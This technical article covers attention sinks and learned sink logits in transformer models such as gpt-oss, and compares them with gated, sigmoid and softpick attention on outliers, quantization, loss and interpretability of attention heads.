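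Learning $b$ lets training set the logit level at which a head is idle. Suppose a head reads 128 tokens and should usually give them a total weight of 1%. With the off-by-one softmax, it has to push all 128 logits down to about −9.4. With $b = 9.4$, it can leave them at zero, where they start in training. In either case, for a single matching token to raise the total weight to 90%, its logit has to be about 11.6 above the others, so the sink logit doesn't reduce the range of logits in step 2 of the outlier hypothesis.

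Sink logits add very few parameters. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers of 64 heads, so it has 2,304 sink logits among its 116.8 billion parameters. Su and colleagues class sink logits as the most parameter-efficient form of learned attention bias. Each head has its own sink logit, but the heads share keys and values in groups of eight, so an ordinary sink token would need a value vector small enough for all eight heads at once.

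A blog post by gokamoda (2026) points out a side effect. In gpt-oss, each value vector includes a learned constant $c$, so $v_j = W x_j + c$, where $x_j$ is the vector that the layer reads for token $j$. The head's weighted sum is then

$$r_i = \sum_j a_{ij} W x_j + \Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\Big)\, c$$

Ordinary softmax weights sum to one, so a head using them adds the same $c$ at every token. In gpt-oss the gate scales $c$, so the head in the worked example adds only 12% of it. A head can therefore switch on and off both a fixed vector and the information it gathers from other tokens. The attention layer also has an output bias that the gate does not affect, so the layer adds that constant to the residual stream even if all 64 heads output nothing.

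### Why sink logits suit sliding windows

Half of the layers in gpt-oss use a sliding window, where each token attends only to itself and the 127 tokens before it. This saves a lot of memory and computing time on long texts. The other half are dense layers, where a token can attend to everything before it.

In a sliding-window layer, the first token is outside the window from the 129th position on, so a head can't use it as a sink. With ordinary softmax, the head would have to put its unneeded attention on recent tokens, which usually carry information that other heads need. The sink logit is available at every position and doesn't take up a place in the window.

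*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) gives an example of attention shifting to the tokens available inside the window. It examined the sliding-window layers of Gemma-4, a model that reads both images and text, using prompts with some text, an image and then a question. When the image was so long that the earlier text fell outside the window, image tokens received 51 to 60% of the question's attention. With a shorter version of the same image, the whole prompt fitted inside the window. The image's share fell to between 14 and 19%, and the text before it received 37 to 49%. Little of this went to the text's own sink token, so the heads weren't simply returning to their usual sink. The result still suggests that the image received so much attention partly because the earlier text was unavailable.

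Windows also limit the effect of text length. The number of tokens can add at most $\ln 128$, or about 4.9, to $L_i$. If every logit is −4 and $b = 4$, a head's total weight stays at 0.04 once its window is full. In a dense layer, the same logits would give 0.98 at the models' maximum length of 131,072 tokens. A fixed $b$ is therefore easier to use in the sliding-window layers, although OpenAI put one in every head of both kinds of layer.

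### Adding the sink to attention code

The simplest method treats the sink as one more column in the table of logits. OpenAI's reference code, which Unsloth reproduces, works as follows:

1. Compute the logits, divide them by $\sqrt{d}$ and mask the tokens that the head can't read.
2. Append $b$ as an extra column and apply ordinary softmax.
3. Drop the extra column and multiply the remaining weights by the value vectors.

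If the four words of "The old cat slept" have logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the sink logit is 1, softmax over all five gives weights of 0.52, 0.19, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.19. Dropping the last weight, which belongs to the sink, leaves the words with a total weight of 0.81.

The code has to append $b$ after scaling the other logits. The heads of gpt-oss have $d = 64$, so dividing the sink logit by $\sqrt{d}$ as well would turn 4 into 0.5 and raise the total weight in the worked example from 0.12 to 0.82. To avoid overflow, the code should also subtract the largest entry in each row, including $b$, before taking exponentials, as Hugging Face's version does explicitly.

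Storing every logit makes this method impractical for long texts. At 131,072 tokens, one dense layer with 64 heads would need about 1.1 trillion logits. FlashAttention and similar GPU programs avoid storing them all by processing the keys in blocks. For each query, they keep only the largest logit so far ($m$), a running sum of exponentials ($\ell$) and a running weighted sum of value vectors.

Liu, in *Implementing Flash-Attention with Softmax Offset (Sinks)*, shows how little has to change. After the last block, the program adds the sink's term to the running sum,

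$$\ell \leftarrow \ell + e^{b-m},$$

and then divides the weighted sum of value vectors by $\ell$ as usual. It also stores the new log-sum, which includes the sink, for computing gradients. Liu treats the whole added term as the learned parameter and requires it to be positive. Learning $b$ instead makes the term positive automatically. Converted to $b$, Liu's gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = -\sum_i a_{i,\text{sink}}\; r_i \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_i}$$

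where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $a_{i,\text{sink}}$ is the sink's share of the weight at token $i$. The dot product is positive when a longer output would increase the loss. In that case training raises $b$ and makes the head quieter. If the sink's share is close to zero, so is the gradient, and a head with a very low $b$ would learn to use its sink only slowly.

As with the off-by-one softmax, programmers can also leave the attention program unchanged and multiply its output by the gate, which here is $\sigma(L_i - b)$. Hugging Face's *GptOss*, the documentation for its version of the models, describes this method for Flex Attention, a PyTorch tool that lets programmers modify logits one at a time. The rescaling needs only one number per query, $L_i$, so the difficulty with using PyTorch's standard attention function is getting that number from it. The same page rules out that function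 on the grounds that sinks require access to all the logits.

Unsloth tried both methods and found that rescaling gave somewhat higher numerical error, so it kept the extra entry among the keys. It also warned that FlashAttention-3 could not compute gradients for sinks at the time, which made it unsuitable for training gpt-oss. A smaller problem is that the example code for Flex Attention counts the current token on top of the window, which would give 129 tokens where OpenAI's code allows 128.

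Microsoft's ONNX Runtime already supported the off-by-one softmax. ONNX Runtime's *[CPU] GQA supports head_sink input for smooth softmax* generalized this to a list of sink logits, one for each head. If the list is missing, the software uses a sink logit of 0, which restores the constant 1 in the softmax denominator.

For graphics processors, ONNX Runtime's *[CUDA] Support head_sink in flash attention for GQA* compares two places to add the sink. It can be added with the first block of keys, which keeps the core algorithm consistent but requires changes in several places, or during the final normalization, where most of the change fits into one function. The developers chose the second, which made the arithmetic slightly awkward because the program has by then scaled the running sum but not the largest logit.

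### What OpenAI has not published

In its description of the architecture, OpenAI doesn't compare models with and without sink logits or report measurements of attention sinks or activation outliers. It also doesn't explain why it let each head learn its own sink logit, how it initialized the logits, or whether it included them because of the sliding windows. The learned values are among the downloadable parameters, but they can't show how the models would have turned out with a different design.

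Fu and colleagues averaged each head's total attention weight in gpt-oss-20b over many tokens. The average was high for some heads and low for many others, so the sink logits do let heads output little in practice. They also describe models with sink logits as free of the first-token sink.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), however, found first-token sinks in gpt-oss-20b, particularly in the middle layers, along with massive activations. The sinks' strength rose and fell from layer to layer, probably because heads in sliding-window layers often can't reach the first token while those in dense layers can. The results may disagree because they come from different heads and layers.

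The same paper suggests that the first-token sink survives because a sink logit has no value vector. A real token can add a small, nearly constant vector to a head's output, and the model may still need the first token to do this. The derivation by gokamoda weakens this explanation, because the sink logit does control how much of the constant $c$ the head adds. But the sink logit can only scale $c$ down as the head attends less to real tokens, whereas a first-token sink adds its vector most strongly when the head ignores all other tokens.

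gpt-oss also still has large outliers. Unsloth found that fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b entirely in 16-bit floating-point arithmetic failed at step 50, and that some activations were too large for the format. It traced huge outliers to the final matrices of the feed-forward networks, the part of the model that produces outliers according to step 3 of the hypothesis. Unsloth doesn't report which tokens the values belong to, so they could be massive activations, outlier dimensions or both.

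This casts doubt on MIT Han Lab's speculation that sink logits allow gpt-oss to work with 4-bit weights. OpenAI quantized the weights of the models' many small feed-forward networks, which hold over 90% of the parameters, to 4.25 bits each. It did this during post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason and use tools, so the models could adapt to the rounding. Weight quantization also doesn't require activations to fit on a coarse grid, so activation outliers interfere with it much less than with W8A8.

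### Later models and their developers' tests

Xiaomi adopted the gpt-oss design and published the comparison that OpenAI had not. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters, 39 sliding-window layers and nine global layers. As in gpt-oss, the global layers are dense and the windows are 128 tokens long. This layout cuts key and value memory on long texts almost sixfold, but earlier work had found that small windows and few global layers can make a model considerably worse.

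To test the design, Xiaomi trained versions of a 32-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens each. The table gives scores on general knowledge (MMLU), difficult reasoning tasks (BBH), trivia (TriviaQA) and mathematics (GSM8K and MATH):

| Attention layers | Sink logits | MMLU | BBH | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All global | No | 57.3 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 34.2 | 9.5 |
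| Mixed, 128-token windows | No | 54.9 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 36.9 | 8.9 |
| Mixed, 128-token windows | Yes | 58.3 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 36.9 | 10.3 |
| Mixed, 512-token windows | Yes | 58.3 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 37.9 | 10.0 |

The second and third rows differ only in the sink logits, which raised four of the five scores and left GSM8K unchanged. The average gain was 1.9 points. Without sink logits, the mixed model was worse than the all-global one on every test except GSM8K, and with them it was better on all five. This is good evidence that sink logits help a model with short windows, although a second training run of each version would show how much of the difference is chance.

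Xiaomi did not test an all-global model with sink logits, so the experiment can't show whether they help when the first token is always in reach. Xiaomi also credits sink logits with preserving performance on long texts, but its long-text results don't include a windowed model without them. With sink logits, the model with 128-token windows matched or beat the all-global one on all four long-text tests, but the model with 512-token windows did much worse on three of them, so sink logits alone don't guarantee good long-text results. Xiaomi measured neither outliers nor quantization. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on a later model in the series, describes the same pattern of global layers and 128-token windows and refers readers to an earlier report for design details.

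The Chinese company MiniMax tested sink logits but left them out of the final design of its sparse attention method. The method, described in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), uses a small additional network to select blocks of earlier tokens for each group of heads to attend to. Lai and colleagues tried gpt-oss-style sink logits on a pilot model with 10.5 billion parameters. In some heads, the learned sink took most of the unneeded attention, but in others the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity on texts from agent tasks, such as software engineering, did not improve consistently. The other reasons for leaving sink logits out were that they added parameters and complicated the code.

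The two companies' results are compatible. In MiniMax's design, heads can attend to the first token from any position if the selection network picks its block, and the network learned to pick it in all layers and heads without a rule requiring it. In most of Xiaomi's layers, heads can no longer attend to the first token after 128 positions. Sink logits may therefore improve performance mainly when a model has no permanent sink of its own. But the two experiments also differ in model size, training data and measures, so this is only a plausible explanation.

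*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two more models with sink logits, one with 284 billion parameters and one with 1.6 trillion, both with contexts of up to a million tokens. The formula is the same as in gpt-oss, with one learned number per head, and DeepSeek credits both OpenAI and Xiao and colleagues. The paper calls the method a "trick" and notes that a head's total weight can fall close to zero, but it doesn't compare the method with a version that lacks it.

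The architecture may explain why DeepSeek-V4 includes sink logits. To save memory, the model merges the keys and values of several neighboring tokens into one compressed entry, and heads read these entries along with a short window of recent tokens. Once the first token has left the window, it no longer has an entry of its own. Each compressed entry serves as both key and value, and the model normalizes it to a standard size just before attention. An ordinary sink token combines a high logit with a very small value vector, which a compressed entry can't easily do. The output matrix might still cancel an entry's contribution, but a sink logit is a much simpler way for the head to output nothing.

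## Experiments comparing learned sinks, gates and attention without normalization

Several other groups have trained models that differ mainly in how a head can output nothing. A learned key, a gate on the head's output and attention without normalization all nearly eliminate the first-token sink. Their effects on loss are harder to compare, partly because a gate does more than let a head output nothing.

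### A learned key takes over the sink

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 5 billion tokens each. In the standard model, 18% of heads had a sink on the first token. In one variant, every head had an extra key $k^*$, which it learned during training, with a value vector fixed at zero. The weights on the real tokens are then

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{q_i \cdot k^*/\sqrt{d}} + \sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

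They compared this with three other additions, including the learned token that Xiao and colleagues had put in front of every text:

| Addition | Heads with a sink on the addition | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% | 3.73 | Yes |
| Learned token | 74.1% | 0% | 3.72 | Yes, at the learned token |
| Learned key and value | 72.8% | 0.04% | 3.72 | No |
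| Learned key, value of zero | 73.3% | 0% | 3.72 | No |
| Learned value only | – | 17.5% | 3.73 | Yes |

Every addition that included a key moved the sink off the first token without increasing the loss. The model with a learned token still had massive activations, probably because that token passes through all the layers like any other, so the network still has to make its key stand out in each one. A learned key, by contrast, comes directly from the parameters. This supports the earlier conclusion that massive activations come from making a real token's key stand out.

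The share of heads with a sink also rose fourfold. The extra key is the same in every text, which probably makes it easier to learn than an arbitrary first token. When Gu and colleagues instead started every training text with the same token, 74% of heads had a sink on it. Training settings also change this share a lot. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 increased it from 18% to 41%, and cutting the learning rate to a quarter reduced it to 3%, so small differences in sink rates between papers could come from training settings alone.

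Heads use the extra learned key only if its value vector is small. When the researchers fixed that vector at length 20, with a single nonzero coordinate, only 1.5% of heads had a sink on the learned key, while 26% had one on the first token. The loss was 3.71, so the model did just as well with an ordinary sink.

A learned key is more flexible than a sink logit because its logit, $q_i \cdot k^*/\sqrt{d}$, changes with the query. If the real tokens give $L_i = 2$ for two queries, and the learned key has a logit of 6 for the first and −2 for the second, the head's total weight on real tokens is 0.02 for the first query and 0.98 for the second. With a sink logit of 2, it would be 0.50 for both. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) implements sink logits as a restricted kind of learned key. The code adds a constant coordinate to every query and gives the extra key a non-zero entry only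 in that coordinate.

The success of learned keys is therefore only indirect evidence for sink logits, although a very limited key also works to some extent. When Gu and colleagues trained only one of the key's 96 coordinates, 32% of heads had a sink on that key and 5% had one on the first token.

In their appendix, they also multiply the softmax denominator by a constant so that the weights sum to a fixed number other than 1. With a sum of 0.1, sinks fell from 18% to 4% of heads and the loss rose from 3.73 to 3.76. Unlike Miller's proposal, this change doesn't let a head reduce its total when nothing matches. They also prove that it is equivalent to training the output matrix with a different starting size and different optimizer settings.

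### Attention without a fixed total

Sigmoid attention drops normalization altogether. Each weight depends only on that token's own logit,

$$a_{ij} = \sigma(s_{ij}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_{ij}}},$$

so a head's total weight can be anything from almost zero to almost the number of tokens. In the 60-million-parameter models, sigmoid attention reduced the share of heads with sinks to 0.4% and the loss from 3.73 to 3.70. Gu and colleagues divided the weights by their total to make these sink measurements comparable. When they built that division into the model itself, sinks came back in 30% of heads and the loss was 3.74. The sum-to-one constraint therefore seems to cause sinks even without softmax's exponential.

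At 1 billion parameters, sigmoid attention cut sinks from 45% to 2.5% of heads, again with no massive activations. But its loss was higher than softmax's (3.10 versus 3.07, or about 3% higher perplexity), whereas in the small model it had been lower. Sigmoid attention also produces very large outputs at the start of training, when logits are close to zero. A head attending to 2,048 tokens then gives each a weight of about 0.5, for a total of about 1,000. Qiu and colleagues (2026) link sigmoid attention's training instability to these large early outputs, although the 1-billion-parameter model had no stability problems during later fine-tuning.

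*Softpick* (2025) keeps a denominator but lets the total fall below one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\max(e^{s_{ij}}-1,\,0)}{\sum_l |e^{s_{il}}-1|}$$

A token with a negative logit gets a weight of exactly zero but still adds to the denominator. For "The old cat slept", with logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the weights are 0.73, 0.20, 0 and 0. If every logit is 5 lower, all four weights are zero.

The absolute value in the denominator lets tokens with negative logits receive a gradient. An earlier version left them out and performed worse than ordinary softmax after longer training, possibly because some heads had stopped learning. The change helps only when at least one logit is positive. If all the logits are negative, small changes to them leave every weight at zero, so the head gets no gradient from that update, as with clipped softmax.

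The *Softpick* experiments trained models with 340 million parameters on 52 billion tokens and models with 1.8 billion on 104 billion. The sink counts again use a threshold of 0.3:

| Parameters | Attention | Heads with sinks | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340M | Softmax | 63% | 33,511 | 240 | 23.9 |
| | Softpick | 0% | 341 | 45 | 24.3 |
| 1.8B | Softmax | 15% | 74,457 | 371 | 15.1 |
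| | Softpick | 0% | 2,193 | 102 | 17.9 |

These kurtosis figures pool many tokens, so massive activations affect them strongly. Softpick's final training loss was only 0.004 higher than softmax's in the smaller model but 0.12 higher in the larger one. The larger softpick model also did worse on every benchmark, with an accuracy of 43.5% on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), compared with 49.4% for softmax. Quantizing the weights hurt the small softpick model less than the small softmax model. At 1.8 billion parameters this advantage was unclear, because the softpick model was already much worse before quantization.

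*Softpick* suggests that the function gives relevant tokens too little weight in long texts. The formula makes this plausible. If one token has a logit of 3 and 100 others have −2, softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.60 and softpick gives it 0.18. With 1,000 others, the weights fall to 0.13 and 0.02. A softmax head can make irrelevant tokens negligible by lowering their logits further, but in softpick this raises each token's contribution to the denominator towards 1, so the head would have to keep their logits close to zero instead.

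### Gated attention

Gated attention leaves softmax unchanged and multiplies the head's output by a learned factor:

$$r_i' = \sigma(w \cdot x_i)\, r_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the layer's input vector for the current token, and $w$ is a learned vector for each head. Some versions use a separate factor for each coordinate of the output. Because the factor doesn't depend on the logits, a head's attention weights and the scale of its output can vary independently.

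On OPT-125M, where clipping had failed, Bondarenko and colleagues found that gated attention lowered perplexity from 15.84 to 15.55 before quantization and from 21.2 to 16.0 after W8A8 quantization. Gating therefore removed most of the perplexity increase caused by quantization.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested more than 30 variants at Alibaba's Qwen team. Their main comparison used models with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for any one token, trained on 400 billion tokens. The largest activation below is an average over layers:

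| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On each output coordinate | 0.12 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| On each output coordinate, shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 0.22 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On each output coordinate, same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
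| On each output coordinate, limited to 0.5–1 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The gate in the last row is a good test of the no-op explanation because it depends on the token but can never reduce an output by more than half. With this gate, sinks and massive activations stayed almost as strong as without one. They nearly disappeared only when each head had its own gate that could close at some tokens and open at others. The gate on value vectors removed most of the massive activations but left a substantial sink, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that sinks don't need massive activations.

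The perplexities suggest, however, that much of the benefit does not come from letting heads output nothing. The limited gate achieved almost half of the full gate's improvement. Another model normalized each head's output to a standard size, which should prevent the head from outputting nothing, and it reached a perplexity of 5.847, about two-thirds of the full gate's improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to added nonlinearity. In a standard head, the value and output matrices act as a single linear map of limited rank because there is no nonlinear step between them. Putting a gate or a normalization step there lets the head compute more complicated functions.

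Extra parameters don't explain the gain from gating. Gates on every coordinate added 201 million parameters, but using that many for additional query heads instead lowered perplexity only to 5.953. One gate per head added 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity to 5.792.

Gates also made training more stable. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with 48 layers diverged at a learning rate of 0.008 without gates but trained well with them. The gated model had little advantage on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, the length used in training. After the researchers extended both models to 128,000 tokens without retraining, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark and the standard model scored 31.7. The researchers suggest that ordinary sinks adapt poorly to the changed position encoding used for the extension.

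Qwen3-Next and later Qwen models use gated attention. In the 2026 paper, Qiu and colleagues found that the largest activation in Qwen3-Next's residual stream was 38.5. In Qwen3-235B, an earlier model without gates, two coordinates of the first token exceeded 1,000. One coordinate of Qwen3-Next's residual stream was still larger than the others at every token. The two models differ in other ways, but the pattern matches the controlled experiments.

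### Outliers as scaling factors

The remaining outlier dimension may also have a function. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* proposed that outliers in attention act as context-dependent scaling factors and that gates can replace them. Qiu and colleagues extend the idea to outlier dimensions. They call these dimensions residual sinks because a large coordinate makes RMSNorm shrink all the others, just as a large exponential on the sink token makes softmax shrink the weights of all other tokens.

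One experiment tested whether outliers are useless by-products by clipping them while training models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. If they were useless, clipping should do little harm. In a standard model, whose largest activation was about 6,000, clipping the residual stream at 100 made training diverge. With gated attention, training did not diverge even with clipping at 10, though the loss was slightly higher. Massive activations therefore seem to serve a necessary function in a standard model, and gates can perform much of that function.

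The evidence is less consistent on whether rescaling by normalization is also necessary. Qiu and colleagues replaced normalization with a function that squashes each coordinate separately, so one coordinate cannot shrink the others. The largest activation fell to 73, but the loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216. Adding gates after both attention and the squashing function reduced the loss to 1.969. Sun and colleagues made a similar replacement in their 7-billion-parameter models with almost no change in perplexity, so the increase in loss may depend on the exact function and training settings.

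Another experiment resembles a sink logit for the residual stream. It multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor before normalization, so the network can create the outlier there instead of carrying it from layer to layer. In the 2-billion-parameter model with gated attention, this cut the largest activation from 2,800 to 640 and slightly lowered the loss. But in a 24-billion-parameter model, it made 4-bit quantization more harmful. Quantizing weights and activations lowered the average benchmark score by 1.8 points with gated attention alone and by 3.2 points with the factors added. With gates after normalization instead of these factors, the score fell by 1.4 points, from a higher starting level. Moving an outlier into the parameters may make it appear at another step of the computation.

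Sink logits don't remove this second source of outliers either. Qiu and colleagues found that certain coordinates of gpt-oss were large at all tokens, which agrees with the earlier result that the off-by-one softmax removes massive activations but not outlier dimensions. None of the 22 configurations in their main table uses sink logits, so the table doesn't compare sink logits with gates in training.

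### Sink logits, gates and head collapse

Fu and colleagues made that comparison with models of 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They also studied head collapse, their name for a model's tendency to rely on the same few heads while the others contribute little. They measured a head's importance by its average gate value. For ordinary softmax and sink logits, the gate value is one minus the weight on the sink. They measured a layer's imbalance as the standard deviation of its heads' importance divided by the mean.

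Imbalance grew during training with all three kinds of attention. It appeared earliest with gates, which can silence a head from the first step, and more gradually with sink logits and ordinary softmax. A model with ordinary softmax first has to learn a small value vector for its sink token. To counteract collapse, Fu and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{\text{layers}} H \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of importance}}{\text{mean importance}}\right)^2$$

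where $H$ is the number of heads in a layer and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The table gives the average score on ten benchmarks, along with the validation loss in bits per byte, where lower is better:

| Parameters | Attention | Loss | Score | Loss with penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Softmax | 0.8152 | 39.5 | 0.8123 | 40.8 |
| | Sink logits | 0.8123 | 40.3 | 0.8116 | 41.1 |
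| | Gates | 0.8176 | 40.4 | 0.8121 | 41.4 |
| 1B | Softmax | 0.7591 | 42.6 | 0.7562 | 43.4 |
| | Sink logits | 0.7583 | 43.3 | 0.7567 | 43.8 |
| | Gates | 0.7572 | 42.7 | 0.7547 | 44.0 |
| 2B | Softmax | 0.7243 | 45.5 | 0.7198 | 46.8 |
| | Sink logits | 0.7226 | 46.4 | 0.7202 | 46.5 |
| | Gates | 0.7232 | 46.3 | 0.7197 | 47.7 |

Sink logits beat ordinary softmax on both loss and average score at every size when neither had the penalty. The paper ranks gates first, but without the penalty they had the highest average score only at 0.6 billion parameters, where their loss was the worst of the three. With the penalty, gates had the best score at every size.

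The differences are small enough that a single benchmark can change which method has the higher average. At 1 billion parameters, sink logits raised the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, from 47.1 to 58.1. Without BoolQ, ordinary softmax has the higher average, 42.1 against 41.6. Sink logits let heads output nothing, but they don't make a model use its heads evenly. Adding the penalty to ordinary softmax helped more than switching to sink logits at all three sizes.

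Wang measured smaller effects more reliably by training each version from three random initializations and comparing runs with the same initialization and data order. One version gates each value vector with a sigmoid of a learned linear function of that vector. The table gives the average reduction in validation loss compared with ordinary softmax:

| Addition | 10M parameters | 50M | 124M | 350M |
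|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 (off-by-one softmax) | 0.0160 | – | – | – |
| Learned sink token | 0.0025 | – | – | – |
| Sink logits | 0.0185 | 0.0068 | 0.0052 | 0.0103 |
| Value gates | 0.0113 | 0.0094 | 0.0091 | – |
| Sink logits and value gates | 0.0221 | 0.0133 | 0.0106 | 0.0193 |

The first column compares Miller's constant with OpenAI's learned version. Sink logits did better in all three pairs of runs, but the constant alone provided about 86% of the benefit. The learned sink token made no clear difference to loss, although it had worked very well in the cache-eviction test. At 350 million parameters, sink logits improved the loss by 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026 in the three runs, so their average is a poor guide to the typical gain.

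Wang distinguishes between abstention, in which a head outputs nothing, and noise filtering, in which it suppresses value vectors with unhelpful content. Sink logits allow only abstention. Value gates mainly filter, because their factor depends on the token being read and not on the query. Adding value gates to a model with sink logits lowered the loss by 0.004 at 10 million parameters and by 0.009 at 350 million. At the larger size, filtering made up almost half of the combined benefit. This fits the results from Alibaba, where a gate that couldn't close still achieved almost half of the improvement, although that gate acted on outputs and not on individual values.

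The attention weights confirm that value gates and sink logits work differently. In the 124-million-parameter models, the first token received 6.0% of attention with ordinary softmax, 7.1% with value gates and 0.5% with sink logits. Sink logits also returned the first token's value vector to an ordinary size. The share of attention going to the sink logits grew from 12% in the smallest models to 54% in the largest.

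That is much more than the 11% the first token received in the largest standard model. Much of the difference seems to come from attention that had been spread over other tokens with short value vectors. The shortest quarter of value vectors received 46% of attention in the standard model and 13% with sink logits. This also made the model more robust. When Wang added a moderate amount of unrelated content to these vectors, the loss rose by 0.119 in the standard model and 0.015 with sink logits.

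### Is a fixed sink too inflexible?

Bae and colleagues object that a sink logit can't adapt to the input and propose affine-scaled attention as an alternative. A small learned function computes a scale $\alpha_i$ for each head from the current token, and the new weights are

$$a_{ij}' = \alpha_i\, a_{ij} + \frac{\bar{\alpha} - \alpha_i}{N}$$

where $a_{ij}$ are the ordinary softmax weights, $\bar{\alpha}$ is a running average of the scale and $N$ is the length of the sequence. They trained three sizes of model on 20 billion tokens to imitate larger models, and also tested gated attention at two of the sizes. Accuracy is the average over six reasoning benchmarks:

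| Parameters | Attention | Training loss | Perplexity on C4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Softmax | 2.82 | 71.7 | 50.6% |
| | Sink logits | 2.83 | 81.5 | 50.8% |
| | Affine-scaled | 2.82 | 70.6 | 51.3% |
| 1B | Softmax | 2.73 | 61.9 | 56.7% |
| | Sink logits | 2.73 | 68.3 | 56.7% |
| | Gates | 2.71 | 56.6 | 57.1% |
| | Affine-scaled | 2.72 | 58.9 | 57.2% |
| 3B | Softmax | 2.65 | 44.9 | 60.8% |
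| | Sink logits | 2.65 | 48.5 | 61.6% |
| | Gates | 2.65 | 44.6 | 61.6% |
| | Affine-scaled | 2.64 | 40.8 | 62.4% |

Sink logits had their worst result in these comparisons on C4, where perplexity was 8 to 14% higher than with ordinary softmax. But training losses were nearly identical and accuracy was equal or better, so the problem seems specific to that evaluation. At 3 billion parameters, sink logits matched the accuracy of gates, which added 264 million parameters. Affine-scaled attention had the best accuracy at every size.

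It's doubtful that affine-scaled attention wins because heads can adjust their total weight more freely. By the formula, the total at position $t$ is

$$\alpha_i + \frac{t}{N}(\bar{\alpha} - \alpha_i)$$

The total depends on the token early in the sequence, but at the last position it is always $\bar{\alpha}$. At that position, the scale instead changes how much the head mixes its focused attention with an even average over all tokens. The method may therefore work because it controls how concentrated attention is, which a sink logit can't do.

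Alibaba's input-independent gate left 36% of attention on the first token, but this result doesn't support the objection either, because that gate multiplies a head's output by the same factors at every token. A head with a sink logit can still vary its total weight from token to token, which was enough to nearly eliminate the first-token sink in Wang's models.

Some production models with sink logits still attend to the first token. Fu and colleagues report that the first token receives substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, and suggest that it absorbs attention the sink logits do not. In gpt-oss-20b, Wang found that the built-in sink takes 48% of attention in sliding-window layers and 34% in dense layers. Six of the twelve dense layers also put 9 to 17% on the first token. The first token's value vectors in those six layers were 1.1 to 2.9 times the usual length, so the heads can't be using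 it to output nothing. This supports the earlier suggestion that heads may attend to the first token for the vector it adds.

The measurements also help explain the conflicting reports about gpt-oss. Qiu and colleagues saw no first-token sinks, but they averaged attention over all layers, which would make moderate sinks in six layers easy to miss. They also found no massive activations, which still contradicts *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*.

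The objection has some merit, but outside the C4 test a fixed threshold seems to worsen loss or accuracy only slightly. Comparing a sink logit with the learned key tested by Gu and colleagues would test the objection more directly, because the main difference between them is that the key's logit can change with the query.

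## Effects on interpreting attention heads and activations

With the off-by-one softmax or a learned sink logit, a head's attention weights for each token sum to less than one, and the missing weight shows how inactive the head is at that token. These changes may also make the residual stream easier to study, but only where they remove the outliers that distort common measurements.

### Reading the missing weight

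A head's output can't be longer than its total weight times the longest value vector it reads:

$$\lVert r_i \rVert \le \Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\Big)\max_j \lVert v_j \rVert$$

If a head's attention weights sum to only 0.1, its output is at most a tenth as long as the longest value vector. In an ordinary softmax head, a weight of 0.9 on the first token is evidence of a no-op only if that token's value vector is small.

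The table compares two heads that update the last token of "The old cat slept". The last three words have the same value vectors as in the first section, and "The" has a value vector of (0.01, 0):

| Weights | The | old | cat | slept | Missing | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 | (0.11, 0.13) |
| Head with a sink logit | 0 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.90 | (0.10, 0.13) |
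| Same head, rescaled to sum to one | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | (1.00, 1.30) |

The first two heads add nearly the same vector to the residual stream. The third row shows the second head's weights after a plot rescales them to sum to one. The head then seems to attend strongly to "old", and the plotted weights imply an output vector ten times its actual length. Recomputing the weights from queries and keys with ordinary softmax causes the same error. Showing the sink as an extra column avoids it.

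Missing weight is still an imperfect measure of inactivity. A head with no missing weight may output almost nothing because the value vectors it reads are small or cancel out. Value vectors differ in size between heads, so a head with half its weight missing may have a larger output than one with none missing. With clipped softmax, a head also loses weight when it averages over many tokens, even if that average is useful.

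### Inferring inactivity in ordinary models

The usual sign of an inactive head in an ordinary model is a large weight on the first token. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared this sign with 11 other scores in 14 models. They set the outputs of the heads identified by each score to zero, selecting the heads separately for each text, and measured accuracy on MMLU. On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The best score in eight of the models was the average length of a head's output vectors relative to those of other heads in its layer. First-token weight alone missed more than 7% of the inactive heads, because a head can also be inactive when it attends to several tokens with small value vectors.

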